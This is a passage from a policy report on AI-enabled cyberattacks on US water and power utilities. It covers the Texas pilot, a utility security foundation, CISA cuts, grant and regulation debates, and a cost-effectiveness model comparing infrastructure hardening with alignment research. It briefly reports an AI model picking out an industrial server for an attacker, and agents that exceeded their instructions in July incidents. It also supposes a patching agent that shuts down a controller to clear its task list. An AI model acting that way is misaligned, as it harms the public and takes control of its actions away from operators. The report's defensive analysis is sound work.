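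One of the companies, Reflection AI, promotes open-weight models that run on a utility's own computers. The utility would not have to send drawings and logs to an outside company, and the model could keep working if the internet connection failed. But the utility would need a suitable computer and someone to maintain it, and attackers can use the same kind of model.

Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The teams would have to finish 400 a week to visit them all in 26 weeks, so the pilot can realistically only help some utilities and test methods that others could copy.

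The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027, so its full results aren't available yet. The launch announcements described services and participants but set no public target, such as a number of controllers to take off the internet. That number would be easy to collect and more informative than the number of flaws found. In September, the White House was already planning to extend the approach beyond water, according to the headline *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If officials choose only utilities that volunteer and have staff to spare, the pilot could succeed in Texas without showing whether the approach would work in the towns that most need help.

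### The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation

On October 20, 2026, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) announced a foundation for US water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. It offers monitoring software, hardware, installation help and staff training at no charge. The package is mostly conventional security rather than AI, but it supplies things AI tools need, such as recorded network traffic and someone who can respond to a warning.

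The founders committed about $10 million in money and services to a first phase for up to 500 utilities, or about $20,000 each if the foundation fills every place. More than 50,000 organisations are small enough to qualify, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. Covering the rest at the same rate would cost about $1 billion. Part of the $10 million is the founders' own products and services, so the total depends on how they price them.

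The foundation extends an existing Dragos programme that gives more than 100 utilities free use of the company's monitoring platform. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that utilities can stay in the new programme without a time limit and that no government is involved. The open-ended term is an advantage over a six-month pilot, because controllers bought this year may run for decades. After the July attacks, the National Rural Water Association started a separate programme in which five security companies share information about threats and patches.

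Two of the founders also have a business connection. In June, Accenture agreed to buy a majority of Dragos in deals that valued the combined security business at $4.175 billion, according to *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal* (Alspach, 2026). Free installations could bring in future customers and give Dragos more data about attacks. A utility can still benefit from the donated monitoring, but an independent evaluation should compare it with cheaper steps, such as removing an unneeded modem. The launch materials state whom the founders intend to serve but don't yet show that participants have become safer.

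### Whether AI companies are repairing damage they help cause

AI companies can be criticized for offering help with a problem their own products make worse. The attacker in Monterrey used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude picked out the industrial server as a target. A company can profit both from selling models that add to the risk and from selling defenses against it. Anthropic accepts the factual part of this criticism, writing in the Cyber Mission announcement that people can misuse frontier models to exploit vulnerabilities.

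Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues that the skills that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let a criminal exploit it. The company therefore blocks most security work on its generally available models and gives vetted professionals fuller access at three levels. Anthropic also argues that defenders should get a head start, because other developers will soon have similar capabilities and may be less careful with them.

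The argument depends on how well the blocks work. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model widely, and that it knew of no other developer that had. By October its public models included Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls conservative. These may stop a casual criminal, but they do nothing about open-weight models from other developers.

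A head start also helps a plant less than it helps a software company, because open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones within months, and a plant may wait that long for a chance to install a finished patch. Industrial suppliers started late as well. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that they pressed for access in the spring, after the first rollout left them out. Hitachi joined in June, and the programme dedicated to infrastructure began in October, about six months after technology and finance companies got access.

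The capability would probably spread anyway, but timing still matters. If strong hacking models had arrived a year later, owners could have changed the passwords on old controllers and put gateways in front of them, though they could not have replaced many. Companies that speed up frontier AI development leave owners less time to do this work, and donated tools only partly make up for the loss. Those tools are still just as useful to the utilities that get them.

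### AI inside the control system

A defensive tool that only reads data adds little danger, but more and more owners are considering AI that acts on the process. On December 3, 2025, nine cyber agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on this. The risks they name include bypassed safety processes and drift, in which an AI's model of the process gradually stops matching the plant.

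In the earlier chlorine example, impurities used up 1.0 milligram per litre and the pump added 1.5, leaving a residual of 0.5. Suppose an AI system sets the dose from a forecast it learned from past seasons. If a new source of pollution upstream raises the demand to 1.3 and the AI, working as trained, keeps adding 1.5, the residual falls to 0.2 without any attack. An ordinary control loop would correct this using the analyser's reading, but the AI would not if its designers had let the forecast override that reading.

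Robert M. Lee of Dragos thinks infrastructure owners are adopting AI faster than they can monitor it. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he writes that pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI shortens testing and weakens the scrutiny of new suppliers.

He describes two ways this could go wrong. An AI supplier could fail in a market downturn and its product could suddenly disappear, leaving the plant to run by hand or on its old controls. Or something could break and nobody could find out why, because the plant had kept no record of what the AI did. An owner who can't tell whether the cause was a cyberattack, a malfunction or a bad decision by the AI doesn't know what to fix before restarting.

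Lee's company, Dragos, sells monitoring, which is one of his main recommendations. He cites Dragos data showing that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 days across the industry. Organisations that can afford thorough monitoring probably also have more staff and better backups, so monitoring probably doesn't account for the whole 37-day difference. Lee gives no figures for how many plants have put AI in control, so his claim that adoption is outpacing monitoring is a judgement. It is plausible because so few industrial networks have any monitoring, although early adopters of AI may be better equipped than average. His advice to test AI as strictly as any other control system, and to list everything that depends on it, does not require buying anything from Dragos.

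AI used for defense can itself be misaligned or misused. An agent that patches PLCs needs permission to change their programs, which is the same permission an intruder wants. In the July incidents, agents from leading developers went beyond their instructions to finish a task. An agent told to clear a list of vulnerabilities might shut down a controller because a device that is off can't be hacked. A criminal who stole the password to the agent's account would have the same access as the agent.

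Owners can get much of the benefit without that risk. A model on the office side of a one-way link can read the plant's data, look for intruders and draft repairs, but it can't send commands to the plant. Engineers review its work and install the repairs they approve. This is slower, and the delay could be harmful during a fast attack. As a narrow exception, owners might let the model disconnect outside suppliers during an alert, provided staff have checked that the plant runs safely without them.

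### Whether AI favours attack or defence

So far AI seems to help attackers more than defenders in OT, and the advantage is clearer for breaking in than for causing physical damage. Attackers can use it from their first search onwards, and they lose little if an attempt fails. Wieczorek put the cost of studying an obscure device at "$3 and three minutes". Forescout's controller test cost far more and needed expert help, so his figure seems exaggerated for effect. Both sums are small compared with the cost of shutting down a plant to install a patch.

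A patch can help attackers until it is installed. Specialists told Alspach that an attacker can use AI to examine a manufacturer's patch for clues about the flaw it fixes. Those clues are of little use against office computers that install the patch overnight, but a plant that waits a year for its next shutdown is exposed for that year. If defenders find more flaws, plants that patch slowly could therefore become less safe in the short run, unless manufacturers also publish protections that owners can apply around the unpatched device.

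Defenders are better placed with ordinary software, because its makers can update most customers quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that automated tools end up helping defenders should therefore apply better to gateways and SCADA servers than to old PLCs.

Industrial defenders have some advantages. A control network carries much the same messages every day, so unusual ones should stand out more than they would on an office network, if someone records them. A model that writes code faster doesn't make relief valves or separate shutdown circuits easier to defeat. Neither the Monterrey intrusion nor the August advisory involved confirmed physical damage, which is some evidence that these obstacles still hinder attackers. However, *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, forecasts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and attributes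 unfixed old weaknesses to underinvestment, or "tech on the cheap".

The industry's proposals reflect the limits of AI as a defence. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. One group of its 18 recommendations is about making AI defences usable in OT, but the coalition wants US policy on AI security to make the ability to keep operating through an attack a central aim. Its members sell security products, so emphasising resilience, much of which is storage, drills and spare parts, goes somewhat against their interest.

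The balance could change if new controllers accept updates without stopping the process and manufacturers learn to test AI-written fixes on realistic copies of their customers' plants. A fair test would put defenders with AI against attackers with AI and make the defenders work within a real plant's limits on staff and downtime. If defenders could restart a controller whenever they liked, the test would overstate AI's usefulness to a plant.

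## Funding and legal requirements

Most of the measures that would have stopped the July attacks are cheap, and federal agencies had recommended them for years. Many utilities had not adopted them, partly because they lacked money and staff and partly because no rule clearly required them to.

### Why small utilities spend too little

A utility pays the whole cost of protecting its plant, but other people bear much of the loss when the plant stops, a mismatch economists call an externality. Suppose a security measure costs a town's water utility $15,000 a year and cuts the yearly probability of a serious outage from 3% to 1%. An outage would cost the utility $100,000 in repairs and overtime, and would cost residents, shops, a clinic and a food factory another $2 million. The measure then saves the utility an average of $2,000 a year, far less than it costs. It saves the utility and everyone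 else a combined $42,000 a year, so the town as a whole would gain $27,000 a year.

A publicly owned utility may not fully account for its residents' losses, even though they elect the people who run the town. Residents can't see whether a controller has a default password, but they notice a higher water bill immediately. Some of the losses also fall outside the town. If attackers learn a contractor's standard design at one utility, they can use it against the contractor's other customers. Almost none of the benefit of being prepared for a nationwide attack by misused or misaligned AI shows up in any one town's budget.

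Small utilities also have fewer customers to share fixed costs. The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation's support is worth about $20,000 per utility, or roughly $12 per resident in Braham, which has 1,700 people. In Plymouth, which has 80,000 people, spending ten times as much would cost $2.50 per resident.

Courts could in principle make utilities pay for the losses they cause, but a small town could not afford the damages, and many public bodies have some legal immunity. Realistically, governments can pay for security, require it, or do both.

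### CISA's budget and staff

CISA is the federal agency that helps infrastructure owners most directly, through free tests, warnings and local advisers. It has become much smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* gives these figures, by US fiscal year:

| Year | Budget | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 3,395 |
| 2025 | $2,873 million | 3,178 |
| 2026 | $2,605 million | 2,285 (end of March) |
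| 2027 | $2,487 million (requested) | – |

CISA's staff shrank by a third between the end of fiscal 2024 and March 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the acting director planned to hire 300 people to fill some of the gaps. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine how the losses had affected CISA's work. They wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost expertise.

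News reports differed widely on the size of the CISA cut that the White House proposed for 2027. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* used the figure from the budget summary, but ASIS International pointed out that the budget's appendix showed a reduction of about $360 million. The request is $386 million below the 2025 level. Congress made $268 million of that reduction in its 2026 budget, which it passed a few weeks after the request came out, so the further cut is $118 million, or 4.5%.

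The specific services CISA would cut matter more to a utility than the total reduction. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the request would remove 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments improve their defences. It would also cut $19.3 million from the team that tests infrastructure owners' security by attacking their networks with permission. That could mean 240 fewer tests a year, a drop of about 60%, which implies that CISA now does about 400 a year at around $80,000 each. The programme that places intrusion sensors on infrastructure networks would lose 75% of its funding, though CISA attributes that saving to better technology.

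CISA would also lose most of the staff who coordinate with industry. MeriTalk reports that the request would eliminate 120 of the 145 positions in the agency's stakeholder engagement programme. It would add some positions, including 50 junior coordinators to work with the states and eight people to help other agencies advise their sectors, such as water. These additions are small, and coordinators can't do the work of specialists who have tested facilities such as pumping stations.

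### Grants and utilities' own spending

The largest federal programme for local cybersecurity has been the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, or roughly 74 cents per person per year. States had to pass most of the money on to local governments, which could spend it on schools, courts and police departments as well as water plants. The last instalment was for 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's list of FEMA grants for 2026 and 2027 has no separate line for a successor. States may spend some of their general homeland security grants on cybersecurity, but the White House asked to cut the main one from $494 million in 2026 to $351 million in 2027. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that uncertainty over federal grants leaves communities more vulnerable.

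Funding specifically for water security is scarcer and has mostly gone to larger systems. The EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects, and the grants also cover protection against extreme weather. An earlier round, opened in August 2025, offered just over $9 million (EPA, 2025). Only systems serving at least 10,000 people can apply, so Braham would not qualify.

The 2021 infrastructure law gave the Department of Energy $250 million over five years for a programme to improve cybersecurity at rural and municipal power companies. The US has about 900 electricity cooperatives and 2,000 municipal utilities, so each would get about $17,000 a year if the money were divided equally. The department instead funds selected projects and shared technical help, which suits small utilities that could not manage their own grants.

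Utilities' own spending is poorly documented. In a 2021 survey of about 600 water utilities by the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, about 45% reported spending less than 1% of their budget on operational technology (OT) security. For a utility with a budget of $500,000, that is less than $5,000 a year, or at most 33 hours of a consultant's time at $150 an hour. The survey is five years old and relied on voluntary responses, but nothing since suggests a large increase among the smallest systems. After the July attacks, AWWA (2026), the main association of US water utilities, wrote to Congress that the sector had historically received fewer resources than other critical infrastructure.

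### What a basic standard would cost

There is no accepted estimate of what it would cost to bring every US water system up to a basic level of security, partly because nobody knows how many systems fall below it. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky write in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that about 80% lack basic protections, but they take the figure from a senator's press release. Federal inspections and outside scans have produced very different figures, depending on what they looked for.

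Hardening US drinking water systems might cost roughly $1.9 billion, or less than $6 per resident. According to Kramer and his co-authors, the US has about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. Giving each small system a package like the foundation's, at $20,000, would cost $900 million. Spending $200,000 on each medium or large system would add $990 million. The $200,000 is a guess, and a large city could need many times that amount. The estimate also leaves out wastewater and the yearly cost of maintenance and staff.

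Even if the estimate for the security package is several times too low, security would be a small part of what water systems need. In 2023 the EPA estimated that repairing and improving drinking water infrastructure, mostly pipes and treatment plants, would cost $625 billion over 20 years. The security package would add about 0.3% to that. Competing needs help explain why security work gets postponed, since a council facing a burst main has a more visible use for its money, but the cost is not a good reason for the country as a whole to leave the work undone.

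Public estimates for electricity are even harder to find. Large power companies usually recover security spending through customers' bills, with a regulator's approval, and they rarely publish how much of it goes to control systems. Adding up their budgets would not answer the question anyway, because the companies that spend the most already have to meet mandatory standards.

### Mandatory standards for the power grid

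The North American bulk power grid, which consists mainly of large power stations and high-voltage lines, has had mandatory cybersecurity standards since the late 2000s. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, Congress gave a federal regulator the authority to approve reliability standards. An organisation called NERC drafts the standards with the industry and audits compliance. Fines in the US can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

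Owners first sort their systems by how much harm losing each one could do to the grid. Systems in higher categories must meet stricter rules on network barriers, remote access, staff training, updates and recovery plans. As in consequence-driven engineering, the requirements depend on what a failure would do rather than on the device's age or brand.

The arrangement suits an interconnected grid, where one company's failure can black out its neighbours. Having the industry help write the rules has reduced disputes over technical details, though it gives companies a chance to weaken or delay the rules.

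The standards mostly don't apply to the state-regulated local lines that deliver power to homes, and small generators may also fall below the thresholds. This gap is growing. In Poland, attackers targeted more than 30 small wind and solar farms at once. Small farms can matter a great deal when dozens use the same equipment, even if each has little effect by itself.

### The EPA's withdrawn rule for water

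In March 2023 the EPA tried to introduce similar checks for water without a new law. States already inspect public water systems regularly, and the agency issued a memo interpreting the existing rules as requiring inspectors to assess cybersecurity too.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA, and water utility associations joined them. They argued that the agency was creating a new obligation without the necessary legal authority or public consultation. States also objected that their inspectors knew about pipes and disinfection but lacked the training to assess a control network, and small utilities worried about the cost of repairs. An appeals court suspended the memo in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October, six weeks before hackers took over the controller in Aliquippa.

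The memo would probably not have prevented that attack, since inspectors could have reached only some of the systems by then. It might have made more difference in 2026. States must inspect most community water systems at least every three years, so a full round would have ended around March, before the July campaign. Inspectors who asked only about default passwords and remote access could have found many of the weaknesses the attackers used, although some would have missed an undocumented modem.

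The remaining requirements are much narrower. Under a 2018 law, water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan. They only have to certify to the EPA that they have done so, and they don't routinely submit the assessment. Kramer and his co-authors add that the agency can order repairs of critical flaws in an emergency. The roughly 45,000 smaller systems don't have to do the assessment.

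### Bills introduced after the July attacks

On August 10, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would give the EPA the explicit authority it lacked in 2023. According to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Schiff's office, a committee of water specialists would advise the EPA, which would set minimum security standards that vary with a system's size and risk. The EPA could order a utility to correct serious weaknesses. The wastewater rules would apply only to large plants.

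The bill addresses several objections from 2023. States could take over enforcement if they had the capacity, or leave it to the EPA. The security documents utilities submit would be exempt from disclosure. The bill would also authorise $300 million for drinking water security and $300 million for wastewater. Kramer and his co-authors describe the combined $600 million as a yearly sum.

An equal split of $300 million among about 50,000 drinking water systems would give each one $6,000. The full sum would pay for a $20,000 package at every small system in three years if the larger systems got nothing. But the bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to provide it in a separate budget law. The bill would also send the money through state revolving funds, which mainly make low-interest loans. A town would have to repay a loan even though part of the benefit goes to others,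 so small utilities would need grants or forgiven loans.

Two less prominent provisions of the bill could give the government better information. The EPA would have to publish measures of the sector's progress and inspect a representative sample of systems each year, which would allow a national estimate. The bill would also expand a federal law on cyber incident reporting to cover utilities owned by state and local governments, which Schiff's office says are currently exempt. CISA did not publish a national count for July 2026 until late August.

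The bill's prospects are uncertain. In *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, Willson (2026) attributes nearly two decades of failed attempts to lawmakers' reluctance to put new requirements on the smallest systems. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks frightening but argued that utilities needed more resources. She thinks utilities are new to this kind of threat and don't yet know what help to request. Schiff's spokesperson told Willson that Schiff might try to attach the bill to a larger package before the end of the year.

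Other proposals offer help without new requirements:

- The Water Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which Tom Cotton and Ruben Gallego introduced in May 2025, would expand grants and training for community water systems (*Cotton, Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen America’s Water Infrastructure* (2025)).
- The Cybersecurity for Rural Water Systems Act would send travelling specialists to small utilities. SecurityInformed reports that the National Rural Water Association, with 31,000 members, supports it.
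- The AI Cyber Defense Act, from September 2026, would create a $100 million CISA pilot that gives infrastructure operators free access to frontier AI models, as Starks (2026) reports in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*.

The travelling specialists suit small utilities best, because one person could remove forgotten modems and change passwords in many towns. The $100 million for AI models could instead fund a $20,000 package at each of 5,000 utilities.

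Some operators support mandates. The association of private water companies has long supported national standards, according to a statement from Senator Gallego's office. Its members tend to be larger and can usually ask a regulator to let them recover the cost. A town council worried about water bills may find that harder. AWWA has supported an industry-led body that would write water standards under EPA oversight, much as NERC does for the grid. Such a body could produce more practical rules, but it would need inspectors and money like any other arrangement.

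Even a bill that passed soon would take years to have its full effect, because the EPA would have to consult the sector, write the standards and give utilities time to comply. John Gallagher of Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will keep the advantage as long as defence depends on budget cycles and "multiyear legislative processes". Grants and visits from technicians can start earlier and help utilities remove exposed controllers before the standards are final.

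### EU and UK rules for essential services

The European Union's first directive on network security, from 2016, required operators of essential services to manage cyber risks. The current version, NIS2, covers 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water and wastewater. Operators have to secure their suppliers and remote access, plan for continued operation, and send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held responsible for failures. EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline.

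The UK kept its own version of the first directive after leaving the EU. Its 2018 regulations allow fines of up to £17 million and leave much of the detail to sector regulators. These regulators judge whether an operator has achieved certain outcomes, such as controlling who can reach its systems, rather than prescribing particular products. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025, extends the rules to more suppliers, including companies that manage other organisations' IT. This addresses the danger of a single contractor giving many clients the same weakness.

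The EU, UK and US rules all leave out many small operators:

| Rules | Operators mainly covered | Operators mainly left out |
|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Large power stations and high-voltage lines | Local power lines, many small generators |
| US drinking water law of 2018 | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | About 45,000 smaller systems |
| EU NIS2 | Organisations with about 50 or more staff | Most smaller organisations |
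| UK regulations of 2018 | Water suppliers serving 200,000 or more people, power generators of 2 gigawatts or more | Smaller suppliers and generators |

These thresholds are reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people for the least paperwork. They work less well when an attacker can use one method against hundreds of small sites. The government described the British generator that closed for four days in July as "small-scale", so it was probably far below the 2-gigawatt threshold unless it belonged to a much larger group.

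The UK has an easier task in water because fewer than 20 large regional companies supply most people in England and Wales. A high threshold therefore leaves out few customers, and each company can afford specialists. American towns could get some of this advantage by sharing a security team, without merging their utilities. If 20 towns with 2,000 residents each shared one specialist who cost $150,000 a year, each town would pay $7,500, or $3.75 per resident.

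### Whether mandates improve security

No study has isolated how much these rules reduce successful attacks, because serious attacks are rare and the organisations that must comply differ from the rest in many other ways. US power companies under NERC's standards have had no blackout caused by hackers, while water utilities without comparable standards suffered dozens of intrusions in July. But the power companies are larger and richer, and attackers may have chosen water utilities because they were easier targets or because attacks on water frighten the public more.

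Evidence from water systems suggests that mandates fail without outside checks. The law already required these systems to assess their risks, yet more than 70% of those the EPA inspected had violated the requirements. For years, utilities could certify their own compliance with little chance that anyone would check.

The grid had a similar problem at first, because owners decided which of their equipment was critical and therefore covered by the rules. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29% of generation owners and operators had reported at least one critical asset. Many had a financial reason to report none. NERC later replaced the owners' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power station, which brought many more sites under the rules.

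Audits can find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its mandatory security standards. Some of the violations had lasted for years, so a large company can remain non-compliant for a long time even when the standards are mandatory.

European evidence comes mostly from the operators themselves. In a 2020 survey of 251 organisations in five countries, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA found that a typical project to comply with the first directive cost about €175,000. UK government reviews found that operators had improved their security since 2018, but the reviews relied heavily on what operators and regulators reported. A company that has just paid for a compliance project has reason to believe it worked, so while these surveys are good evidence that the rules made companies spend more, they are weaker evidence that the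 spending stopped attackers.

Detailed rules can also waste effort. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration issued pipeline operators a list of specific measures. Companies complained that some suited offices better than pipelines, and within about a year the agency replaced much of the list with required outcomes that companies could reach in their own way. The change gave engineers more freedom but required inspectors who could judge whether a company's method worked.

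Researchers could use the 3,300-person threshold in US water law to get better evidence on whether planning requirements improve security. Utilities serving 3,400 people should be very similar to those serving 3,200, apart from their legal duties, so researchers could compare how many in each group have exposed controllers or practise manual operation. A clear difference would be some evidence that the duty helps, while no difference would suggest that planning requirements alone do little.

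Small operators have the strongest case against a mandate when it comes without help. A utility with two employees may hire a consultant to fill in the forms for a new standard, using up money that could have bought a gateway. Crichton and colleagues found that gaps in resources between infrastructure operators strongly affect how well they can manage risks from AI, and recommended money and staff for the poorer ones. The smallest utilities would be better served by a short mandate that an inspector could check in one visit: no control device reachable from the internet, no default passwords, an offline backup and a yearly drill in manual operation.

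### The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations

The OT Cyber Coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in November 2026. They cover stronger baseline cybersecurity, the use of AI-enabled defences in OT, and greater resilience during disruptions. Companies such as Claroty, Forescout and Nozomi Networks founded the coalition. Its members sell OT security, so they would gain from rules or grants that increased demand for monitoring and access control.

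The July attacks most strongly support the baseline recommendations, which overlap with the Water Cyber Shield Act. The members' commercial interest matters most in the details of a standard, since requiring a particular kind of monitoring would help vendors more than requiring a utility to disconnect an unneeded modem.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would fund AI defences. Equipment makers and large operators would probably benefit more than small plants, which often lack the network records and staff these defences need.

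Resilience has the least dedicated funding, even though storage, spare controllers and practised crews would remain useful against stronger attackers. The water bill would reserve its funds for "cybersecurity needs", and a state official might not count a larger water tank or a hardwired float switch as one. Congress could settle this by extending eligibility to any measure that keeps a plant safe or running after its control system fails, even if the measure contains no computer.

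## Cost-effectiveness compared with alignment research

Utilities and governments pay for most industrial security, while charities and AI companies pay for most alignment research. A funder choosing between them needs to know how much money each field already gets and how much risk another dollar would remove in each.

### Yearly spending on alignment research

No published spending figure covers alignment research alone. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder in the field, groups technical safety research with security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It committed $168 million across these areas in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Some of its AI grants clearly pay for alignment research,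 such as $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by researcher Geoffrey Irving. Others are less direct, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on November 1, lists 13 funders. Their entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they include policy work and career grants. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses, including the $250 million Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI resilience grants.

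Public funding appears to be much smaller, though nobody has published a full count. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, has pooled a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, added $1 million for four projects, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which they don't disclose. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $1 million each in annual pay and overheads, the companies spend $300 million a year on staff, and computing could cost more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes for an economic model that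 a leading company gives safety research 5% of its computing power. He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and with a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

Outside the companies, the world spends somewhat under $2 billion a year on AI safety work, broadly defined, and an unknown share of that goes to alignment research. The annual total is about the same as the rough estimate above for the one-time cost of giving US drinking water systems basic protection.

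### The closest published comparison

Nobody has published a direct comparison between hardening control systems and alignment research. The closest is *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), which compares AI safety work with preparing people to survive a very long loss of electricity, whether from a solar storm, a nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude or a coordinated cyberattack. The paper does not estimate the value of hardening systems to prevent such an outage.

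The preparation would cost about $30 million to $50 million worldwide. That includes $5 million for a backup radio network, with ten stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print instructions. The rest would pay for government plans and for tests of instructions on treating water, making hand tools and farming without fuel. The aim is to keep people fed and cooperating until the power returns.

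The researchers measured both causes by how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would protect. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input and gives a range of results. Most of the inputs to Model 1 came from Denkenberger and a poll of attendees at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Sandberg supplied the inputs to Model 2.

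In Model 2, the average estimates are that global industry collapses with a probability of 0.09% a year, a collapse destroys 7% of humanity's potential, and preparation prevents 3% of that loss for 20 years. Multiplying these gives an expected saving of about 0.004% of humanity's potential for $50 million. Model 1's inputs are much more favorable to preparation. The yearly probability is 0.3%, and the people polled thought on average that preparation would prevent 40% of the loss. Both models also include smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry.

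For AI safety, the researchers adapted earlier estimates of how much one more researcher reduces the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human task. They estimated the value of a dollar given after the field had spent $3 billion. The table gives the average value of preparation relative to AI safety and the probability that preparation is the better use of a dollar.

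| Money spent on preparation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times as good, over 99% | 20 times as good, 99% |
| The average dollar of the full programme | 100 times as good, 95% | 0.2 times as good, 76% |
| The last dollar of the full programme | 20 times as good, 88% | 0.05 times as good, about 50% |

In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation is probably more valuable than the average dollar spent on AI safety. AI safety still has the higher expected value because it has a small chance of being extremely valuable.

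The high estimates for the value of the next dollar come mostly from how little people have spent on preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, which makes the 100,000th dollar 300 times as valuable as the 30 millionth. People had spent less than $100,000 on this kind of preparation. Industrial security has already received billions, so its next dollar does not have the same advantage.

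The inputs are weak. The people polled had just watched a presentation on the subject and chose from very wide ranges. The researchers recorded every answer of "10% to 100%" as 30%, and they knew of no quantitative estimate of the probability of a coordinated cyberattack. They also have ties to the charity ALLFED, which does the work they were evaluating, though two of the four had published on AI safety. The result for the next dollar reversed only when they set seven inputs in Model 1, or four in Model 2, to pessimistic values at the same time. This is reassuring about the estimates for preparation, but they did not run the same test on their AI safety estimates, which predate ChatGPT and most of today's evidence about AI risk.

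Alexandrie and Eden (2023) argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that, under standard models of population growth, other interventions can also produce benefits that last for generations. If so, ranking causes only by how much they reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse undervalues work that mainly helps people alive today, as most industrial security does.

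At the costs Denkenberger and colleagues cite, hardening would compare far worse with AI safety than preparation does. They set hardening aside because protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids around $100 billion, not counting cyber defences. Even if $100 billion prevented every global collapse, hardening in Model 1 would have two and a half times the benefit of preparation at more than 3,000 times the cost. That would make it less cost-effective than AI safety, even though preparation is a hundred times more cost-effective than AI safety. But these estimates mainly cover protecting large electrical equipment, so they are a poor guide to the cost of taking a pump controller off the internet.

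### A simple model of misaligned AI

Let *p* now be the chance that a misaligned AI attacks, *w* the share of its paths to catastrophe that need infrastructure, and *q* the chance that such a path succeeds. If the other paths always succeed, the risk of catastrophe is

*p* × [(1 − *w*) + *w* × *q*]

With the illustrative values *p* = 0.1, *w* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the risk is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.09, or 9%. If hardening cuts *q* by a tenth, to 0.45, the risk falls to 0.089, a reduction of 0.001. If alignment research cuts *p* by a tenth, to 0.09, the risk falls to 0.081, a reduction of 0.009. If the two cuts cost the same, alignment research is nine times as cost-effective in this example.

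The comparison does not depend on how likely an attack is. Dividing one reduction by the other cancels *p* and leaves

1 + (1 − *w*) / (*w* × *q*)

This ratio is how many times cheaper a 10% cut in *q* has to be than a 10% cut in *p* before hardening becomes the better purchase:

| Share of paths that need infrastructure (*w*) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 191 | 39 | 22 |
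| 0.2 | 41 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

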